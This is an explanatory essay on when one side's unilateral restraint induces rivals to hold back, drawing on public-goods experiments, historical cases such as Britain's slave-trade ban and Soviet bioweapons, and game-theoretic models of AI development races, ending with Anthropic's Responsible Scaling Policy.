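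The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile sides to start showing restraint in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, written with the nuclear arms race in mind. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, explains that it is part of a wider policy, and carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return. The concession should be easy to check and leave that side able to defend itself. The first side invites the rival to reciprocate but doesn't dictate how. If the rival responds in kind, the next concession can be bigger, and if the rival tries to exploit the concession, the first side resists firmly but no more than it has to.

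Osgood's method begins with unilateral restraint and gradually makes it conditional. Small first steps limit what a rival can gain by exploiting them. They also limit the loss of bargaining power that Hoel found when a country cuts pollution before negotiations.

In June 1963, President Kennedy similarly announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders less than a year earlier, so they might have reached an agreement without Kennedy's gesture.

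### How many people match restraint?

Laboratory experiments can show how people respond when others make a sacrifice. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put some into a common fund, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens but made the group as a whole 0.6 tokens better off. If everyone gave everything, each student would finish with 32 tokens instead of 20, but a selfish student would give nothing.

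The students filled in a table with how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. Their answers could affect how much money they took home. They played only once, so nobody had a reason to build a reputation.

Half the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing, no matter what the others did. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fit none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did.

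This helps explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly. If everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 10 tokens falls to 3.3 after five rounds. Someone who holds back in the hope that others will follow can therefore expect many to follow partway and a large minority not to follow at all. Forty-four students are a small sample, but later experiments have found conditional cooperators in many other groups.

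### What it costs to lead by example

In other versions of the experiment, one member of the group contributes first and the others see how much before they decide. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the original data from 14 such studies, all of which chose the leader at random. Groups with a leader contributed an average of 50.7 per cent of their tokens, compared with 37.9 per cent in groups without one. Among only the studies that tested both kinds of group, the difference was 11 to 13 percentage points. Contributions fell over time in both, but more slowly in groups with a leader.

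Leaders gave on average 59.6 per cent of their tokens and followers 47.8 per cent, so leaders earned less than followers. With the payoffs from the Zurich experiment, those averages would leave a leader with 24.3 tokens and a follower with 26.7. A member of a leaderless group would have 24.5, about the same as a leader.

In a separate review, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, Eichenseer (2023) reached similar conclusions. Followers gave about 79 per cent of what leaders gave. Leaders usually ended up no worse off than people in groups without a leader, but few people were willing to lead.

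How much the leader's smaller share matters depends on what the tokens are for. A charity that leads by example can be satisfied if the common fund grows and it loses almost nothing. But if the same people then compete for control of the group, the leader starts with 9 per cent less than each follower. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its resources, the leader would beat a single follower 48 per cent of the time. This disadvantage is small, but it could grow if the leader had to go first every year.

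A leader earns more when followers respond strongly. In a four-person group with the Zurich payoffs, contributing an extra token costs the leader 0.6 tokens, and the leader gets back 0.4 for every token the followers add. The leader therefore gains if each of the three followers adds more than half a token in response. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates of this response are around 0.7 tokens per follower, but that probably overstates a leader's influence, because leaders also adjust to what followers have done before. In later rounds, followers tend to respond more to one another than to the leader, so contributions are hard to raise in a group that starts badly.

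Penalties can make free riders contribute too. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let participants pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Participants punished free riders even when they gained nothing by doing so, and punished more heavily the further someone fell below the group's usual contribution. Once free riders faced this threat, contributions rose sharply. Punishers in a laboratory have little to fear from the people they punish, which is rarely true of governments or large companies.

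### Four cases outside the laboratory

These experiments and games suggest that restraint is most likely to spread when rivals can see and check it, when it depends on what they do, and when there is a penalty for going ahead. Few real cases have all these features.

| Restraint | Could rivals see and check it? | Was it conditional? | Was there a penalty for going ahead? | Did others hold back? |
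|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain ends its slave trade, 1807 | Yes, though checking foreign ships was difficult | No | Not at first; later the British navy | Slowly, and mostly under pressure |
| The United States renounces biological weapons, 1969 | They could see the announcement but not check it fully | No | No | Many did; the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| California gives up partisan maps, 2010 | Yes | Not until 2025 | Retaliation from 2025 | Texas did not |
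| Two Massachusetts candidates reject outside advertising, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes, a payment to charity | Yes, for that election |

### Britain and the slave trade

Britain had more to lose than any other country when it banned its slave trade in 1807. Kaufmann and Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow quickly, but most did not.

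American, French, Spanish and other traders took over the markets Britain had left. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production was down to 15 per cent.

Kaufmann and Pape say the slave trade continued "almost unabated" after Britain left it, but their figures suggest that it shrank for a time. European colonies and the United States imported 771,000 people in the 1790s. From 1811 to 1850, traders shipped an average of 525,000 per decade. If Britain's share in the 1790s was 52 per cent, traders from other countries carried about 370,000 people that decade, and their later increase to 525,000 replaced about 39 per cent of Britain's trade. By the late 1840s, traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, enough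 to replace all of it.

These are not clean estimates of the replacement rate, because demand for sugar was growing and British patrols were stopping some of the ships. Britain itself also increased the demand for slaves when it stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than its own in 1846, and production in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply.

Many governments agreed in principle to ban the slave trade, including France in 1815, Spain and Portugal in 1817, and Brazil in 1826. But few would let the British navy search ships flying their flags, and traders switched to whichever flag still protected them, often the American one. The United States had banned slave imports in 1808 but did not agree to searches until 1862.

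Britain therefore turned from setting an example to using money, diplomacy and force. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil soon began enforcing its ban on the trade. Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest.

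Patrols alone achieved much less. According to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery duty at the peak. British patrols freed about 150,000 people over the whole campaign, while traders shipped about 2.1 million between 1811 and 1850 alone.

Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the effort, mostly to disease, and an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. Enforcement accounted for only 0.05 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from lost trade and higher sugar prices, so Britain's own restraint cost far more than making others comply.

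On this evidence, Britain kept the kind of influence that mattered most to the cause despite its restraint. It lost its dominance in sugar, but its navy could still put pressure on the countries that kept trading. A weaker country that made the same sacrifice would probably have lost its trade to others and been unable to do much about it.

Britain did more against slavery when other countries failed to follow its example, whereas a conditional cooperator would have done less. This was partly because Protestant groups outside the Church of England saw slavery as a national sin. After 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of voters and often decided which party governed.

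### American and Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. He extended the ban to toxins a few months later, and the government destroyed its stocks by 1973. The decision did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, and that further work on biological weapons might help poorer countries acquire a cheap way to kill many people.

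The example seemed to work at first. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a treaty banning only biological weapons. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It had no inspectors, and a country that suspected another of cheating could do little more than complain to the United Nations Security Council.

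The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian cover and tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but the West did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

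In the repeated game above, with one round a year, a side that can cheat unnoticed for 17 years will hold back only if the chance of another round is at least 96 per cent. Secrecy also made it harder for the Soviet side to trust the Americans, because destroying stockpiles in public could not prove that there was no hidden laboratory. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and thought the American programme had merely become more secret.

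Critics of unilateral restraint are right that the Soviet Union, the less scrupulous side, ended up with far more biological weapons than the United States. It is harder to show that the American renunciation backfired. The Soviet programme was already decades old in 1969 and might have grown anyway, and the United States gave up weapons it thought it hardly needed. The renunciation also helped produce a treaty that more than 180 countries have since joined. But nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have been more cautious if the Americans had kept their programme or insisted on inspections.

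### Fair maps and unilateral disarmament

American states draw the boundaries of their own congressional districts, usually every 10 years. In many states the ruling party gerrymanders, drawing districts so that it wins more seats for the same number of votes. California's voters gave the job to an independent commission in 2010, even though Democrats controlled the state's legislature. Critics in the party called this unilateral disarmament, because Republicans in states such as Texas kept drawing maps that favored their own party.

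In 2025 President Trump urged Texas to redraw its map early so that Republicans could win five more seats. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Democrats’ Blue Wave Beat Texas’ GOP Gerrymanders* (2026), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote to the governor of Texas offering not to redraw California's map if Texas stopped. Texas went ahead. That November, California's voters approved Proposition 50, which temporarily suspended the state's redistricting commission and introduced a map meant to take five seats from Republicans.

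The threat was visible and credible but poorly designed to stop Texas, because it penalized California Republicans, who had no vote in the Texas legislature. Republicans also had more places to redraw. They hoped for up to four extra seats in Florida, two in Ohio and one each in several other states, according to the Associated Press in *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026). A Supreme Court ruling that weakened protections for Black voters' districts then allowed more redrawing in the South. By June 2026, ABC News's *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026) had declared Republicans the winners.

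Republicans still lost the House of Representatives in November, when Democrats won at least 257 of its 435 seats. Hammann and Birenbaum (2026) reported in *Texas GOP's gerrymander could backfire in U.S. House races* that, on election night, Texas Republicans were on course to lose two seats they already held and gain at most one of the five they had targeted. Republicans lost all nine redrawn districts that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or as leaning towards the Democrats, according to Cameron (2026) in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*.

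Rakich (2026) estimated in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The new maps helped them in Texas and Florida, although North Carolina's may have backfired. Republicans did badly because voters had turned against them, and they would probably have done worse if they had held back from gerrymandering.

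California's retaliation also worked as planned. Miller (2026), in *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation*, reports that voters removed five of the state's Republican members, leaving four. But those seats did not decide who controlled the House, because Democrats would have comfortably exceeded the 218 needed for a majority without them. Democrats might also have won some of the five under the commission's map.

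In 2025, nobody could be sure of such a large victory. Republicans had won 220 seats in 2024, so Democrats would have had the majority if three had gone the other way. In an election that close, a party that let its rival take five seats and took none in return could easily lose control of Congress, although the 2026 margin turned out to be large enough that such restraint would not have changed who won.

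People who care mainly about fair maps have a different complaint. To match Texas, California suspended its use of an independent commission to draw districts, which they wanted other states to copy, and this did not stop Texas. The suspension is temporary, since the new districts expire after the 2030 election. In 2021 the House passed a bill that included a national requirement for independent commissions, which would have bound both parties, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

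### The People's Pledge

In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, the Republican incumbent, Scott Brown, and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren, found a way to make restraint conditional. Outside groups had already bought advertisements attacking both of them. The candidates could not legally stop these groups, so in January they signed the People's Pledge. If an outside group paid for television, radio or online advertising that helped a candidate, that candidate's campaign would give half the cost of the advertising to a charity of the opponent's choice.

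Advertising is public, so each campaign could easily check what the other side's supporters were doing. The penalty also fell on the candidate the advertisers wanted to help. Brown's campaign paid the penalty twice in March after outside groups bought small amounts of advertising, and both sides then largely kept to the agreement until the election, which Warren won. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for limits on political money, later calculated that outside groups accounted for roughly a tenth of spending in the race. They accounted for more than half in that year's Senate races in Virginia and Wisconsin.

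A penalty of half what an outside group spends on advertising can be enough to cancel out the benefit to the candidate. Federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rates in the weeks before an election, so a candidate's dollar usually buys more airtime than an outside group's. If it buys twice as much, a candidate who loses $500,000 because a group spent $1 million on ads loses as much airtime as the group bought. Breaking the pledge would also have embarrassed a candidate who had promised to keep it.

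Several circumstances made agreement easier than in most contests. There were only two candidates, both could raise plenty of money themselves, and neither knew which of them outside groups would help more. The pledge also left out direct mail and phone calls. The two campaigns still spent more than $70 million between them. When Brown ran for the Senate again in 2014, in New Hampshire, his opponent, Jeanne Shaheen, proposed the same pledge and he refused.

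## What do models of AI competition say about a developer that slows alone?

Unlike Texas Republicans, who could redraw their map without any risk of destroying their own party, an AI developer that rushes might cause a disaster that ruins its own business along with everyone else's. Even a selfish rival therefore has some reason to slow down. Economists and AI researchers have built models to work out when that reason is strong enough to change a developer's behavior. The results depend largely on whether the danger comes only from the winner or from everyone who races, and on how rivals respond when one developer slows down.

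### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for everyone. For each team, a disaster is worth 0, winning with an AI that works is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose AI works is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

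Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The follower can just overtake by choosing a safety level of *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth *s* − *Δ* to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader stays ahead only if

*s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster.

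Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a leader that refuses to cut corners, but their formulas can be applied to one. With the same numbers, a leader that insists on complete safety loses to a follower with a safety level just under 0.7. The leader's restraint therefore cedes the decision to the follower, but it also lowers the chance of disaster from 50 to 30 per cent, because the follower no longer has to skimp so much on safety to win.

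That result depends on the follower fearing disaster as much as the leader does. A follower that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to take precautions. To beat it, the leader would have to cut its safety level to just under 0.3, which means about a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader refuses, the follower wins and disaster is certain, so the same restraint increases the risk.

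A smaller prize makes it easier to be careful. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model a race in which the winner has promised to give away part of its profits. If the winner gives half to causes that every team values as highly as its own victory, the effective enmity in the example drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can be completely safe. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so it is a form of conditional restraint.

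### The chance that a rival holds back too

In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argued that AI competition need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two countries could race to build superintelligence, and the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

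Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back if you do. Holding back then carries an extinction risk of

0.1*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

Rushing carries a risk of 0.5, so holding back is safer when 0.6 − 0.5*p* < 0.5, or *p* > 0.2. If extinction is all that matters, a country should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of being matched is greater than one in five.

More generally, let *a* be the risk if you build first, *b* the risk if the rival does, and *c* the risk if neither rushes. Holding back is safer when

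*p* > (*b* − *a*)/(*b* − *c*).

With a more careless rival, a developer needs a higher chance of being matched to justify slowing down. If the rival's AI carried a 90 per cent risk instead of 60, that chance would have to exceed a half. It would also have to exceed a half if the rival's risk stayed at 60 per cent but a joint slowdown cut the risk only to 40.

The one-in-five threshold assumes that a country that rushes always builds first. If both countries rushed and had equal chances, the rival would still build first half the time, and the threshold would drop to one in nine.

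The choice also depends on how much each country dreads the other's victory, not only on the risk of extinction. Suppose a country values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.5, and a world in which neither rushes at 0.75. It should then hold back only if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 63 per cent. If it considers the rival's victory as bad as extinction, it should rush even if it is certain that the rival would hold back. Two people who agree on every estimate of extinction risk can therefore still disagree about restraint.

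Carlsmith argues that each country can be willing to go slow as long as the other does, which makes the situation closer to a stag hunt. If each announces that the other will obviously rush, the prediction may come true. But Carlsmith also warns that some actors don't believe in the danger and will rush whatever anyone else does.

For a developer acting alone, Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" from dropping out of the race. A developer that burns a lead slows down only while it is still ahead, so it can't gain more time than its lead provides. One that drops out can still publish safety research, but whoever stays in the race remains as dangerous as before.

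### What a lead is worth

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can each race or pause. They assume that an AI built by racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk but puts a country at a disadvantage against a rival that races. They calculate each country's chance of winning with a Hirshleifer-type contest formula, which uses the difference between the two sides.

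Let *C* be the loss from a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. If the countries are level and the loser gets nothing, the model's formulas imply that pausing is worthwhile for a country if *C* exceeds 1.6 when its rival also pauses, but only if *C* exceeds 8.9 when its rival races. Between those values, each country does best by matching the other's choice.

The outcome can differ if one country is ahead. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, the leader will pause once *C* passes 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* passes 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This is the situation critics of self-restraint have in mind.

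Yet the leader's pause makes a catastrophe less likely. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 per cent, but it can no longer cause a catastrophe itself, so the overall risk falls from 15 to 6 per cent. The pause would raise the overall risk only if an AI built by the laggard had a more than 51 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the two countries were level, the threshold would be 24 per cent. A careful country can therefore pause more safely when it is ahead, even if its rival is much more careless.

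These figures favour restraint because a pause in this model is only a fixed handicap, and a country that pauses can still win. But a country that waited until it could prove its AI safe might lose its whole lead.

### When a greater danger deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. The core of the argument fits in two lines. Suppose somebody is going to deploy a powerful AI, the winner gets a prize *V*, and the AI causes damage *D* to everyone with probability *q*, whoever deploys it. The winner can expect

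*V* − *qD*,

and the loser −*qD*. The difference is *V*, however large the damage. A player that expects its rival to deploy anyway gains nothing by waiting, so a greater danger does not slow the race. Tan describes a "suicide region", in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the possible damage grows.

The danger cancels out because it is the same whoever wins and waiting cannot prevent deployment. In Carlsmith's example, the danger affects the two countries' choice because they can both wait, which cuts the risk to 10 per cent. Tan contrasts this kind of model, in which players decide whether to start racing, with a race that is already under way. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a slowdown can still lead everyone to stop.

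Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that, in their model, firms race towards something they would be better off without once the market exceeds a certain size. They conclude that giving firms a way to commit to a course of action, or having a cautious public developer enter, can improve matters in some circumstances.

### Slowing down while a rival watches

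Developers can change their speed over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment and observe each other's progress. They published the model in September 2026, the month Amodei called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

The state of their race consists of each firm's capability and a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, and a firm at full speed always advances faster, at a speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm is above the threshold, and the risk depends on how far above it the more capable firm is. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

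Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race for a while but then stops until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both advance at the speed the threshold moves.

The effective hazard determines which pattern can last. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as bad as the actual, changing rate makes it.

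| Effective hazard | Which pattern can last? | Example: *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing | Above 1 |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this limit, both firms think racing is worth the danger. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up when it slows down and its rival does not. If the hazard is above this limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races.

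Between the limits, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, the leader is at the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the rival will pace once it catches up, the leader does best to wait. If the rival will keep racing, the leader earns slightly more by racing (0.3448 per unit of its initial profit flow) than by waiting (0.3396).

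The difference is only 1.5 per cent. A firm that cares only about profit will still race, but a scrupulous one might accept such a small loss. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to society. In this example, however, the leader's sacrifice produces only a temporary safe period, because the rival keeps racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can see each other's models only after deployment, a firm that secretly goes at full speed can build a lead before its rival notices and starts racing too. With the values in the table (a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold), pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.377 if it stays hidden for a quarter of a unit of time, but 0.410 if hidden for a whole unit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could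 shorten the delay in detection. If the effective hazard is above the upper limit, firms can sustain pacing however long detection takes.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) studies a harsher version in which a firm that stops can never restart. If firms get only very noisy information about each other, neither would learn of the other's stop in time to respond, so both may race until disaster. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that the other is rational. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

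Armstrong and colleagues found that information had the opposite effect, with teams generally taking more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities. For two evenly matched teams with the strongest enmity, the risk of disaster was one half when nobody knew anyone's capability and two thirds when everybody did. Each team chose its safety level only once, so it could use information only to judge how much it needed to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use information to reward restraint and punish cheating.

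### One laboratory out of three

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one developer's restraint would achieve in a race among three. In the model, each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. The more it spends, the sooner it builds an AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A year's lead over a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

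In Gan's calibration, racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, reach the goal in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule that maximised their joint value, they would spend 0.06 per cent of their computing power on capability research, take 69 months and run a 6 per cent risk. Gan doesn't report the chance that a laboratory that slows alone would win the prize, but it can be calculated from the model's formulas.

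| Restrained laboratory's research share | Its chance of winning | Each rival's research share | Catastrophe risk | Risk if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 33% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 19% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 0.06% | 1% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule achieves, and the laboratory gives up almost all chance of winning.

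Most of the reduction in risk comes from the laboratory's own slowdown. If its rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent, because one of three equally dangerous projects had nearly stopped. The rivals' response lowers the risk by only about four more points.

Rivals can also speed up. When one laboratory falls back, each rival becomes more likely to win. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, but it can also gain more from a further head start. Let *Π* be the prize, *B* the value that a laboratory keeps even if it loses, and *N* the number of laboratories. Gan shows that if the laboratories start level and one slows slightly, its rivals slow too when

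*Π*/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2),

and speed up when *Π*/*B* is smaller. With three laboratories, the prize has to be more than three times what a loser keeps, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's calibration sets it at exactly three, so rivals ignore a small slowdown and respond only to a large one.

Because all three laboratories are equally safe, the 27 per cent figure measures how little one laboratory achieves by slowing alone, not the harm from handing decisions to careless rivals. Suppose instead that the restrained laboratory was so careful that it caused only a tenth of the total danger. If its rivals did not react, its slowdown would lower the risk from 75 to about 71 per cent. Restraint would achieve less, but it would raise the risk only if the rivals sped up enough to outweigh that reduction.

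Gan's model also implies that handing the lead to a rival can do little harm, because the danger comes from every laboratory's research, whether or not that laboratory wins. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, the danger comes from the winner, so it matters much more who wins. A company worried that a careless rival will control the most powerful AI is making an assumption closer to the one in these two models.

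The size of Gan's results depends on inputs that nobody has measured. The 75 per cent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the 50 per cent research share and set the decisiveness of the contest to match it. If the contest were half as decisive, racing laboratories would spend 8 per cent on research and run a 49 per cent risk. If it were twice as decisive, they would spend 95 per cent and run an 81 per cent risk.

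Each laboratory in Gan's model also picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot slow down a little, see whether rivals follow and then adjust. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves this way without a common rule. Gan's model may therefore understate what conditional restraint could achieve.

The number of competitors also affects how developers use their resources. In Gan's calibration, two laboratories would use 11 per cent of their computing power for research, and four would use 95 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed.

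### How people behave in a race

Experiments can show whether people behave like the calculating players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also brought a higher immediate payoff: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

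The race lasted nine rounds on average, and players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. One reason may be that a single unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. In a nine-round race, that round carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, even with the highest maximum.

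The rival's previous choice was a better predictor of what players did. Among players who were level with their rival and had played safe in the last round, the odds of choosing unsafe development were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. The effect of falling behind was less certain, despite the paper's title. After both had played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern seems to have disappeared or reversed.

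These findings were exploratory, and the researchers caution against reading them as causal. But they fit evidence from public goods experiments that many people match what others do, so a developer that holds back may get some restraint in return. The experiment didn't test whether a shared danger strengthens this response, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### Does safety research slow only the careful?

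Some people concerned about AI risk argue that, without regulation, better safety research could put a more reckless company in the lead. Careful companies would slow down to adopt each new safeguard, while careless ones would ignore it. Even a small gap would then widen, because a more capable model attracts more investment and helps to build the next one.

A simple calculation shows when that would increase the danger. Suppose a careful company wins with probability *w*, its AI carries a risk *a*, and a careless rival's AI carries a higher risk *b*. A new safeguard lowers *a* to *a*′ but also lowers the careful company's chance of winning to *w*′. The overall risk falls if

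*w*′(*b* − *a*′) > *w*(*b* − *a*).

On Carlsmith's figures, the risk is 50 per cent if the careful company wins and 60 per cent if its rival does. If the race starts even, a safeguard that cuts the careful company's risk to 40 per cent lowers the overall risk as long as the company keeps more than a 25 per cent chance of winning. If the two risks are instead 20 and 90 per cent, and the safeguard cuts the 20 to 10, the company has to keep a chance of about 44 per cent. The overhead of a fifth considered earlier would leave it with a 45 per cent chance in the less decisive contest, where the safeguard would slightly lower the overall risk, and a 37 per cent chance in the more decisive one, where it would raise it.

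Gan's calibration suggests a smaller handicap. A laboratory that needed a fifth more computing power for its research would finish about a month later, and its chance of winning would fall only from 33 to 32 per cent. The delay is small because computing power keeps growing, so a slower laboratory has more of it by the time it reaches each stage. Gan assumes that better models speed up research but not that they attract more investment, and the argument relies on both.

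The argument's weakest premise is that careless companies won't adopt the research. They have a commercial reason to adopt anything that makes models more reliable, and a public accident could drive away customers or bring in regulators. They have much less reason to adopt a test that only delays a release.

Formal models differ on how competitors respond when safety research benefits everyone. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. In the example above, raising the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the hazard needed for pacing from 0.5 to 0.1. They assume that progress raises the same threshold for both firms, and that firms then give up less growth by slowing down to match it.

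In Gan's model, laboratories respond to safer technology by racing faster. When safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept their original speed. But they raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the cases Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit, so safety research still reduced the risk overall.

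Neither model includes a safeguard that only careful companies adopt, so neither tests the original argument directly. When only careful companies adopt a safeguard, its cost matters most. Research that makes an existing safeguard cheaper to run helps the careful company catch up, even if its rivals never use the safeguard.

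## How have AI developers written the argument into their safety policies?

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei writes that he expected a careful company to make the whole industry's models safer, not only its own. Anthropic has described this as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that not building AI could put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless.

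A company that makes this bet has reason to hold back a dangerous model, but also reason never to fall far behind. Anthropic's safety policy originally put more weight on holding back and now puts more on not falling far behind.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar document. It described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic later called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. The company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

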